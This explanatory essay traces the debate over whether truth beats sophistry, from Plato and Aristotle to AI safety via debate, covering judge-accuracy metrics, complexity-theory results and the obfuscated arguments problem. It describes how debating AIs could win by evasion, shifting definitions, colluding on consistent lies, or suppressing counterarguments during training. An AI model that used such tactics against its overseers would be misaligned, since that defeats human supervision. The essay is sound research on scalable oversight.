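# Does truth have an advantage over sophistry in adversarial argument?

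## What does it mean to say that truth has an advantage in argument?

Truth has an advantage in argument if a speaker who defends a true answer does better, on the whole, than an equally skilled speaker who defends a false one. Philosophers have disagreed about whether it does since the fourth century BC, mostly with law courts and political assemblies in mind. AI researchers took up the question in 2018, when some proposed supervising AI systems by having two systems debate each other in front of a person.

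### The old dispute

Plato's dialogue *Gorgias* contains the pessimistic case. Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, agrees with Socrates that an orator will persuade a crowd about health better than a doctor can. Socrates then gets him to admit that this is true only when the crowd knows no medicine. The orator therefore doesn't need to know anything about health, only how to appear to the ignorant to know more than the expert. Gorgias sees this as a merit of rhetoric, since one art can then take the place of all the others.

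Aristotle took the other side in *Rhetoric*, writing that true and just things have "a natural tendency to prevail" over their opposites and are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". He concluded that when judges decide wrongly, the fault lies with the speakers who lost. But he granted that some audiences cannot be instructed, so even exact knowledge will not easily convince them. He also held that a sophist and an honest arguer have the same ability and differ in purpose. In that spirit, sophistry is argument that a speaker chooses because it will persuade, whether or not its conclusion is true.

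The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Socrates' orator beats a doctor who presumably has no training in rhetoric, so the speakers are unequal. Aristotle seems to have assumed more nearly equal skill, because otherwise a lost case would show only that the other side had the better speaker. The positions still conflict over the case where the doctor also speaks well but the audience knows no medicine.

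In *Areopagitica*, his 1644 pamphlet against the licensing of books, Milton asked who ever knew Truth to lose to Falsehood "in a free and open encounter". He later conceded that truth at first appears "more unsightly and unplausible than many errors" to eyes dimmed by prejudice and custom. So any advantage he believed in has to emerge during the contest, and a judge who stops at first impressions may miss it.

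In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called the claim that truth always triumphs over persecution one of those "pleasant falsehoods". He listed movements that authorities had crushed, and counted at least twenty reformations before Luther's. This does not contradict Milton, because it concerns persecution rather than free discussion. Mill did think that people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and he saw truth's "real advantage" in rediscovery. If persecutors stamp out a true opinion, somebody will sooner or later rediscover it, until one of its reappearances survives. That advantage works over centuries, so it does not help a judge who has to decide a case today.

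### Why AI made the question practical

Developers train AI models partly on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the scorers cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. The problem grows as models take on work that their supervisors could not do themselves. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

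*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary users are in a similar position, since a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer typically hears one adviser and no opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding an opponent, on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That premise is close to Aristotle's claim, with AI systems as the speakers.

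### Debates, judges and what to compare them with

In this literature, a debate is a contest in which two speakers defend opposing answers and a judge picks one. The judge may be a person or a model, and knows less or is less capable than the debaters. This puts the judge in the position of Plato's ignorant audience, except that the doctor, like the orator, can now argue.

To score the verdicts, experimenters need ground truth, meaning an answer they know independently of the debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used existing question sets and paired each correct answer with an incorrect one. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. The ethicist Sandra Wachter cautioned in Quanta Magazine that results from questions with clearly right answers may not carry over to grey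 areas. Moral questions, which have no answer key, are the hardest of these.

Judge accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline is direct answering, in which the judge hears no argument. The other is consultancy, in which one consultant argues unopposed for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, with the consultant defending the wrong answer half the time.

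Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this last detail makes consultancy rather easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that debate's win over consultancy means only that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) prefers "open" consultancy, where the adviser picks which answer to defend, because nobody then has to argue for something false. Even if debate beats either kind of consultancy, the judge might have done better alone.

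### Four claims that sound alike

"Truth has an advantage" can mean at least four things:

- The true side wins more than half of debates (call this the win-rate claim).
- Judges are more accurate after a debate than they would have been without one (the improvement claim).
- Honesty is the best strategy when both sides play perfectly (the equilibrium claim).
- The true side's advantage grows as both sides become more skilled (the scaling claim).

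The win-rate claim is the easiest to measure. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, count how often the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they run each pairing again with the sides swapped and take the average. They then convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, in which the gap between two players' ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$ gives the first player's chance of winning:

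$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Each model gets one rating for debates in which it defends the correct answer and another for debates in which it defends the incorrect one. The truth advantage is the first rating minus the second, in Elo points. If the two ratings are equal, each side is equally likely to win a debate between two copies of the model. If the true side wins 70% of such debates, the truth advantage is about 147 points.

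The improvement claim also needs a baseline, and it can fail even when the win-rate claim holds. Suppose that judges get 75 out of 100 two-answer questions right when they answer directly. They then hear a debate on each question, and the true side wins 70. Because one debater always argues for the correct answer, the true side's win rate equals the judges' accuracy after debate. The win-rate claim holds comfortably at 70%, but the improvement claim fails because the judges' accuracy has dropped by five points.

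Argument can favour truth and still leave judges worse off. Suppose judges start with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and the debates talk them out of 15 of the right answers and correct 10 of the wrong ones. Debate has then fixed 40% of the mistakes and spoiled only 20% of the correct answers, but the judges end up with 70 right answers instead of 75 because there were three times as many correct answers to spoil. The better a judge is unaided, the larger the truth advantage has to be for debate to improve the judge's accuracy.

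Something like this has happened with real judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded each judge's answer before and after a debate about a little-known technology. When the model Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The true side won nearly four in five of these debates, but the judge would apparently have been more accurate without them, though a drop of that size could still be chance (p = .068). Another model, GPT-5.2, improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, so for them the true side won most debates and the debates also made them more accurate. They started low partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

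Conversely, debate can help judges a lot even when the false side wins most of the time. If a shared misconception limits judges to 30% accuracy unaided and debate raises that to 45%, the false side still wins 55% of the time.

Many experiments cannot separate the two claims, because they let the debaters read a source that the judge cannot. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters argued about a short story that the judge had not read, and in 91% of debates the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. When the judge starts near chance, any win rate above half is an improvement. Debaters also reveal evidence from the source as they argue, so it is hard to tell how much the arguing itself contributed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the passage.

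Judge accuracy can also be high where truth has no advantage. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever answer an AI system chooses to give. This judge scores well because current models mostly choose correct answers, but would believe the system just as readily if it lied. They propose to measure directly the system's incentive to argue for the truth. Let $p_\top$ be the probability that the judge gives to the system's answer when the system argues for the truth, and $p_\bot$ the probability when it argues for a falsehood. Their "agent score difference" is $\log p_\top - \log p_\bot$. A judge who believes the honest system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6 gives a difference of about 0.29. The all-trusting judge gives zero. For a debate in which two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge,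 so it is mainly useful for consultancy and other arrangements with a single speaker.

### Perfect play and growing skill

In most experiments somebody assigns the debaters their sides. The equilibrium claim concerns debaters who choose their own answers and care only about winning. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone, and Irving and colleagues hoped that at every such equilibrium both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned this hope into a definition. Take a question $q$, a state of the world $w$, and any finished debate $t$ that optimal play could produce. Write $o(t,w)$ for the winning answer and $\tau$ for an answer's distance from the truth. The debate is $\epsilon$-truth-promoting if, in every possible world and at every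 equilibrium,

$$\sup_t \tau(q, o(t,w), w) \le \epsilon$$

and simply truth-promoting if $\epsilon$ is zero. The definition looks at the worst case. It allows no averaging over good and bad debates.

The 70% average in the example does not show whether debaters who play to win will be honest. Suppose the true side has a 70% chance on each question separately. A debater who tells the truth then wins 70% of the time against a liar and 50% against another truth-teller, while a debater who lies wins 50% of the time against a liar and 30% against a truth-teller. Telling the truth is better whatever the opponent does, so two debaters who play to win will both be honest on all 100 questions. But the same average could come from 70 questions on which the true side always wins and 30 on which the false side always wins. On those 30, a debater who plays to win gives the false answer. Kovařík and Carey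 expected the false side to win on some real questions. They thought a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer in a debate about which of two immigration policies is better for society.

The equilibrium claim also differs from the win-rate claim because an equilibrium depends on the best arguments there are, while a measured win rate depends on the arguments that particular debaters happened to find. Support for the equilibrium claim therefore has to come largely from proofs, which must assume something about how the judge behaves.

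Experiments come closest to this when they test the scaling claim by varying the debaters' skill and measuring how the truth advantage changes. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of different strength from four language models, partly by generating several candidate arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. The more persuasive debaters, as measured by overall Elo rating, had a larger truth advantage. Kenton and colleagues tested five debaters on a wider range of tasks. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer, which supports the win-rate claim, but their advantage did not grow as clearly with skill, especially on questions where they had no hidden text to quote from.

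Aristotle's remark about blame implies a version of the scaling claim. If bad verdicts happen because good cases are argued badly, better advocates should lead to fewer bad verdicts. Michael and colleagues found some support for this in their debates between people. In 46% of the cases where the judge chose wrongly, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A more skilled debater might have caught it, although a more skilled opponent would also have had more to say.

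## Why would an honest debater be expected to win?

Skill helps liars too, so any advantage for truth has to come from a difference between the two debaters' tasks. Irving and colleagues argue that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend a whole false story while the opponent needs to find only one thing wrong with it.

### The game, and a holiday

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposed a game in which two equally capable AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge picks the winner, and might be told to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. Neither debater has to lie, because both may give the same answer.

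Suppose one debater, Alice, is considering a false answer. Her opponent, Bob, is as capable as she is, so he can probably find the flaw, and he has a reason to look because exposing it would win him the game. If showing the judge a flaw is easier than hiding one, Alice should expect to lose whenever she lies, so her best plan is to tell the truth. The same reasoning applies to Bob. The argument's weak point is its assumption that flaws are easier to show than to hide. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

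Their main example is a debate about where somebody should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate stopped there. Alice then says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge hadn't thought of passports and now prefers Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. They continue until one of them no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge may have felt sure after both the second and third statements, but was missing a relevant fact each time.

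Each debater answers the previous move rather than listing everything that matters to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather. If Alice had responded to the Bali proposal by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

The possible arguments about the holiday form a tree, in which each statement branches into every possible reply. The right answer depends on the whole tree, which is far too big for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters pick their best reply at every turn, the path is evidence about the rest of the tree, since a debater who had a better reply would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an astronomical number of continuations, but a novice who can count the final score can learn something about two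 opening moves by watching strong players finish the game.

This works only if refuting one point is enough to win. In competitive debating, speakers lose credit for leaving some of the other side's arguments unanswered. Here, Bob attacks only the step he thinks is weakest, and the judge should ignore the rest. This is a problem when a case combines many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one of them proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should then state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater who presented it overstated it.

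### Is lying really harder?

One reason to expect an honest debater to win is that a lie has to fit with everything else the judge can check. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argued about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, in front of a judge who couldn't see it. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. In their illustration, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie to protect the last one. Eventually he disputes a pixel without a plausible explanation for it, and Alice reveals that pixel and wins. When people at OpenAI played the game informally, the honest player tended to win, and Irving and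 colleagues usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar.

On the other hand, some falsehoods are simple and take a long time to correct. *The limits of AI safety via debate*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes two debaters who both know that accepted physics is badly wrong. The honest one apparently has to teach the judge a new theory, while the liar can rely on what the judge already believes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the honest debater doesn't have to start with the new theory and only needs to keep pointing out where the old one fails while gradually introducing the replacement. The post's author mostly accepted this, and the two agreed that whether debate works depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Shah's approach requires a patient judge, because one who stops listening after the first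 few flaws may still side with the liar.

### What an opponent adds

Irving and colleagues also offered an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In their analogy, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the human judge is replaced by a computer program that never makes a mistake. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists treat such programs as fast.

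The questions that the judge can answer alone form the class P. The class NP is at least as large, and contains the questions where the judge can confirm a "yes" once somebody supplies the right evidence. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): are there 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another? Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group, and there are far too many to try. But if an adviser hands over 300 names, the judge has only 44,850 pairs to check. Write $H$ for the judge's verdict, $q$ for the question and $x$ for the adviser's evidence. The answer is yes if

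$$\exists x\; H(q,x)$$

which means that there is some $x$ that makes the judge say yes. Irving and colleagues liken this to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model may find answers that the judge could never have found, but the judge has to be able to recognise a good one.

Now ask whether the largest group of mutual friends has exactly 300 members. Alice can name a group of 300. She has no similar way to show that there is no group of 301, because a list of names can prove only that a group exists. Bob can help here. If there is a group of 301, he names it and wins. If he names nothing, the judge concludes that there isn't one. The formula now has a second move, $y$, which belongs to Bob:

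$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

Alice wins if she has a move that makes the judge side with her whatever Bob replies. Debate's extra power comes from what the judge can infer when Bob doesn't object. If Alice claims that no larger group exists, Bob's failure to object is evidence for her claim only if he would have found a larger group had there been one.

Each further move adds another "some" or "every" to the formula. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues proved that for each of these problems there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer.

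They illustrate this with counting prime numbers, and a small case shows how it works. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are four from 0 to 7 and two from 8 to 15, so at least one of her counts must be false. Suppose she claims three for the upper half. Bob picks that half, and she has to split it again. She says there is one prime from 8 to 11, which is true, and two from 12 to 15, which is false. Bob follows the false count through two more splits, until Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and whether 15 is prime. A range of about a trillion numbers would take only 40 splits.

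Nobody has proved that debates with a fixed number of moves give the judge any extra power. If P equals NP, the judge could answer alone any question that such a debate can settle. Fortnow is convinced that the two classes differ, but the problem is still open as of December 2026. Irving and colleagues didn't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They drew the analogy to argue that a weak judge need not limit what a strong system can learn.

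### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial number of steps can still be more than a person has time for. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how few bits the judge can get away with inspecting, counting both the debate transcript and the input that the question is about. Their method is a form of cross-examination. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of the computation that the judge would have used to reach a verdict. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks only that step. If the computation has $m$ elementary steps, Bob's pointer takes $\log_2 m$ bits and the check takes three more:

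$$\text{bits inspected} \le \log_2 m + 3$$

For the judges in the PSPACE theorem, $m$ is at most some power of the input's length $n$, so the total grows only in proportion to $\log n$. If the answer can depend on every bit of the input, the judge needs at least $\log_2 n$ bits, so the total can't grow more slowly than that.

For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a minimum of around 20. If judging took a trillion elementary steps, their formula would give 43, which is still tiny.

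The judge can skip almost everything Alice wrote because Bob has read it and would have objected to any mistake. So the result, like the PSPACE theorem, depends on debaters who miss nothing. It also measures the judge's work by the number of bits read, and reading a bit is not the same as making a human judgment. Anyone can check one step of a computation, but even the smallest disputed step of an argument in ordinary language may be hard to judge.

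### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a serious debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its bright pixels, picked at random. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels to the judge. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. Both were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to evaluate them, so they probably played close to the best possible game.

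| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar names a digit in advance | Honest wins, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The best-known result is the rise in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The judge chose among ten digits when shown random pixels and between two in the debate, although the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. The last column is a fairer comparison with the judge alone, because the judge still chose among all ten digits and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. Debate still raised accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

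The liar did much better when it didn't have to name a digit, because it could then change its lie during the game. In four-pixel games without that requirement, the honest debater won only 51.0% of the time when it moved first.

When the liar did have to name a digit, the lies that worked were mostly 8s and 9s. The liar could most easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels had been more scattered. The liar was winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. Irving and colleagues thought their own rules were probably to blame. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would be bright, but the rules allowed debaters to show only bright pixels.

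The experiment could not show how people would judge, because its judge was a network that had no opinions to defend and did not have to interpret sentences. The debaters also had an easier job than a real adviser, since they only had to know more than the judge, not reason better. People judged the cat-and-dog games, but these games were informal and produced no figures. Irving and colleagues remarked that somebody could believe that debate works in the cat-and-dog games and still doubt that it would talk people out of mistaken moral views.

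### When the rules favour the truth

Kovařík and Carey built a simplified model to find out which questions favour honest debaters. They call it feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, and all a debater can do is reveal one fact per turn, truthfully, for $N$ turns each. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1, such as how likely a claim is to be true. Each debater gives an answer, $a_1$ or $a_2$, and after the last turn the judge forms an estimate $\hat f$ from the facts revealed. The first debater's score is

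$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and the second debater's is the same with the sign reversed. Debaters therefore do best by predicting where the judge will end up, which may not be the truth.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge passed all five of its safety inspections, and it did. Each debater has five turns, so an honest debater can reveal all five results without help. The judge will then reach the right answer, and no debater can gain by giving a different one. The same holds for any question that depends on no more facts than one debater has turns to reveal.

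Now suppose there are ten inspections, each debater still has five turns, and the judge gives the bridge a 50% chance of passing each inspection. The honest debater reveals five passes. The opponent uses all five turns to talk about the colour of the paint. Five results are still unknown, so the judge puts the chance that the bridge passed all ten at $1/2^5$, or about 3%. A debater who says 3% beats one who says that the bridge certainly passed, so two debaters who play to win will both say 3%.

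An ordinary debate wouldn't have to go this way. Alice could say that the bridge passed every inspection and challenge Bob to name one it failed. Whichever he named, she would reveal the result and win in a single turn. Feature debate doesn't allow such claims, and its judge draws no conclusion from Bob's choice of paint over inspections. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this and think that, to succeed, debate probably needs such high-level claims and some way of holding debaters to them. The digit experiment is consistent with this, since the honest side did far better when the liar had to name a digit and stick to it.

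Kovařík and Carey also conclude from the model that if swapping the speaking order changes the outcome a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Suppose the question is whether the bridge passed an odd number of inspections, and the judge expects most results to be failures. Each pass a debater reveals then reverses a confident verdict, so whoever speaks last can win. Irving and colleagues similarly proposed asking for the judge's opinion after each statement to see whether it settles down.

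### What has to be true for the argument to work

The judge has to get the final, smallest question right. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who doesn't know what these are can still see that the conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. They also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They thought that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own limits would matter. They didn't know whether people are above that threshold, and only tests with human judges can show whether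 they are.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to make a system honest. The researchers too assume that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. To make this plausible, they limit their case to questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and leave out questions that involve value judgments.

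The debaters also have to find the flaws. Theory is furthest from practice here, because the PSPACE theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework needed an honest debater who could simulate an exponential number of steps. With real debaters, Bob's silence may mean only that he couldn't find the mistake, and a liar can exploit that with an argument too long and tangled for either of them to check. Bob might also see the flaw and keep quiet. Buhl and colleagues worry that a model in training could avoid certain good counterarguments so that training never reinforces them, and they say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

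Equal skill matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute, as Plato's orator could with the doctor. Developers can match the debaters' skill by having a model debate a copy of itself, although one copy still speaks first unless both speak at once. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. Bob would then easily notice a deliberate lie, even if he still had trouble convincing the judge of it.

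Finally, the debaters must have opposing interests. Irving and colleagues admitted that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training them to deceive. They considered making the contest less adversarial by rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest. But the judge can see only whether they seem honest, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

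## What happens when nobody can find the flaw in a long argument?

If neither debater can find the mistake in an argument, the judge never sees it and the liar can win. Irving and others had raised this as a theoretical possibility. In 2019, Irving and a team at OpenAI saw it happen while testing debate on people.

### Physics puzzles

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training a capable AI system on human ratings to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. They wanted rules that would get the layperson good answers, and had people play the AI systems. Two debaters who understood a question argued about it in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

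The team chose questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks how the water level in a container changes when a floating ice cube with a large air pocket melts. (It doesn't change.) Judges had at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. The team wanted them to be right more than 90% of the time, not just more often than a baseline, and wanted everyone taking part to feel that lying was a losing position.

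The first debates had hardly any rules. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and this didn't work reliably even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. So the researchers repeatedly ran debates, looked at how the liar avoided being caught, and changed the rules.

### How liars avoided losing

The simplest trick was evasion. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice had an uneven density. The liar pretended not to know what that meant and asked a new question. After a few exchanges like this, judges lost track of which points still needed an answer.

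The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters make a few short claims and then object to each other's. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The liar can no longer change the subject at will, and the judge has only a small, specific claim to decide.

Somebody still has to choose which objection to pursue. The judge doesn't know enough to choose well, and a liar who could choose freely might keep returning to the same pointless question. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can follow it to the end and win those points back, but a liar attacking a sound argument loses them because there is no mistake to find.

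The liar could also mislead by dividing a problem up in the wrong way, then making claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer. The honest debater had to pick one claim to attack and couldn't find a false one. The team first tried having both debaters present a positive case at the same time, so that the liar couldn't set the terms alone. Barnes and Christiano later added to every round the question of which answer was better, given what both sides had said. The honest debater could choose to argue that question and explain why the liar's true claims didn't support the conclusion.

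### Cross-examination

Dividing the debate into rounds made a third trick, shifting definitions, more of a problem. Debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, and short phrases are often ambiguous. One debate was about an iceberg with air trapped inside, floating in a tub of water. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

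If the honest debater denied that the displacement increases, the liar could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does push aside more water as it sinks. If the honest debater denied that the water would spill over, the liar could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together, since an increase in their total displacement would make the water spill. Each claim was true under one of these meanings, but neither meaning made both claims true. This was hard to explain to the judge in a few words, and the explanation didn't work reliably.

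The team's remedy was cross-examination, which relies on software being easy to copy. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to the later debate. Suppose Alice is the liar, and Bob asks her copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy can't tell which half of the argument Bob wants to attack, so it can't pick the convenient answer. If it says yes, Bob attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If it says no, he attacks the step from there to the spill. He can also ask several copies and, if their answers differ, show the judge the contradiction.

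People can't be copied, so the team had to improvise. If Alice's answer surprised Bob, the debaters could go back to her original statement, settle what it meant and replay the debate from there. In another version, Alice had a teammate who read the debate only as far as the disputed statement and then answered for her.

In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and allows the evidence for an answer to be exponentially long. The proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

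### The trick that survived

All these remedies help an honest debater who knows where the mistake is. The remaining problem is that the honest debater may not know, which the team first noticed when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes believed that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, though, she could appeal to Bernoulli's principle that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe and therefore a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

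Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false answer, with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, though both may know it exists.

Their simplest example involves RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. By September 2026, the largest number in the same series that anybody had factored was less than half as long, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). In December, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) found no public evidence for rumours that an AI company had broken RSA-2048.

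Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob knows that it isn't, because he has run a primality test, a quick calculation that can show that a number has factors without finding them. Alice picks some number $X$ and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than $X$, other than itself.
2. It has no prime factor of $X$ or more, other than itself.
3. So it is prime.

The false conclusion follows from the two claims, so at least one must be false. But Alice has chosen $X$ so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side, so Bob doesn't know which claim to attack. If he could always tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he found the factor, and nobody knows a practical way to find it.

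So Bob guesses a range, Alice divides it in the same way, and he guesses again. In the last section's debate about counting primes, Bob could follow the false count down to a single number because he knew the true counts. Here he would need about a thousand correct guesses in a row, so he will almost certainly end up disputing a number that isn't a factor. The judge will check it and side with Alice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version where Alice divides the range into many intervals at once, and Bob can be sure of exposing her only by checking them all.

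### An argument for any false claim

Few disputes are about secret primes, but Barnes and Christiano also show how to build an obfuscated argument for any false claim, using only logic. An "if ... then" statement, written with the symbol $\Rightarrow$, counts as false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. Let $F$ be the false claim. Alice picks an unrelated statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and says:

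$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \Rightarrow F$$

Together these imply $F$. Exactly one of them is false (the second if $A$ is true, the first if $A$ is false), but Bob doesn't know which.

She then defends each statement in turn. To defend $A$, she picks another fifty-fifty statement $B$ and says:

$$B \Rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$$

If $A$ is true, both of these are true. If $A$ is false, exactly one is false, depending on $B$. She defends $A \Rightarrow F$ in the same way with a third statement, $C$. She now has four statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of statements and leaves one false, so after seven rounds she has 128 statements.

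Judges would probably find a debate in this form suspicious, so in ordinary language Alice would use claims about the subject instead. Barnes and Christiano suggest she pick a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The claim should be substantial enough to support her answer if the judge assumes it, and sound like something an honest debater would say. She then does the same for that claim, and repeats the process until she is either defending something true or has collected so many useful false assumptions that her answer is easy to defend.

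### One wrong step in a hundred

Bob will probably lose even if the argument is only moderately long. Suppose it has 100 equally plausible steps and exactly one is wrong. If Bob challenges a step at random, he finds the error 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge examines a correct step and Alice wins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also concludes that an opponent can do no better than guess.

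To the judge, each step seems about 99% likely to be correct. Alice says the step is certainly correct, and Bob can honestly say only that it has a 1% chance of being wrong. A judge who misjudges two steps in 100 will make more mistakes than the argument contains.

Checking more steps helps only in proportion. If the judge can check $k$ different steps out of $N$, the chance of finding the error is

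$$P(\text{error found}) = \frac{k}{N}$$

so a 90% chance takes 90 checks. By then the debate has saved hardly any work. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is time for so much checking, both debaters might as well write out their whole arguments for a checker to read.

### Why the obvious replies fail

Bob can't reliably win by naming the step he thinks is weakest. That is usually a good strategy, because the rules require him to find only one flaw, but Alice has built the argument so that no step looks weaker than the rest, and he loses if he picks a sound one. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because she isn't changing her meaning. Even if Bob could read her internal activations, he would learn only that she doesn't believe her conclusion, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

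He could instead say that the conclusion is false, so Alice's argument must contain a mistake. This is true, but Alice can say the same about his argument. In the RSA example, he would present a proof that his primality test works, and she would reply that a step in the proof must be wrong, although she can't say which.

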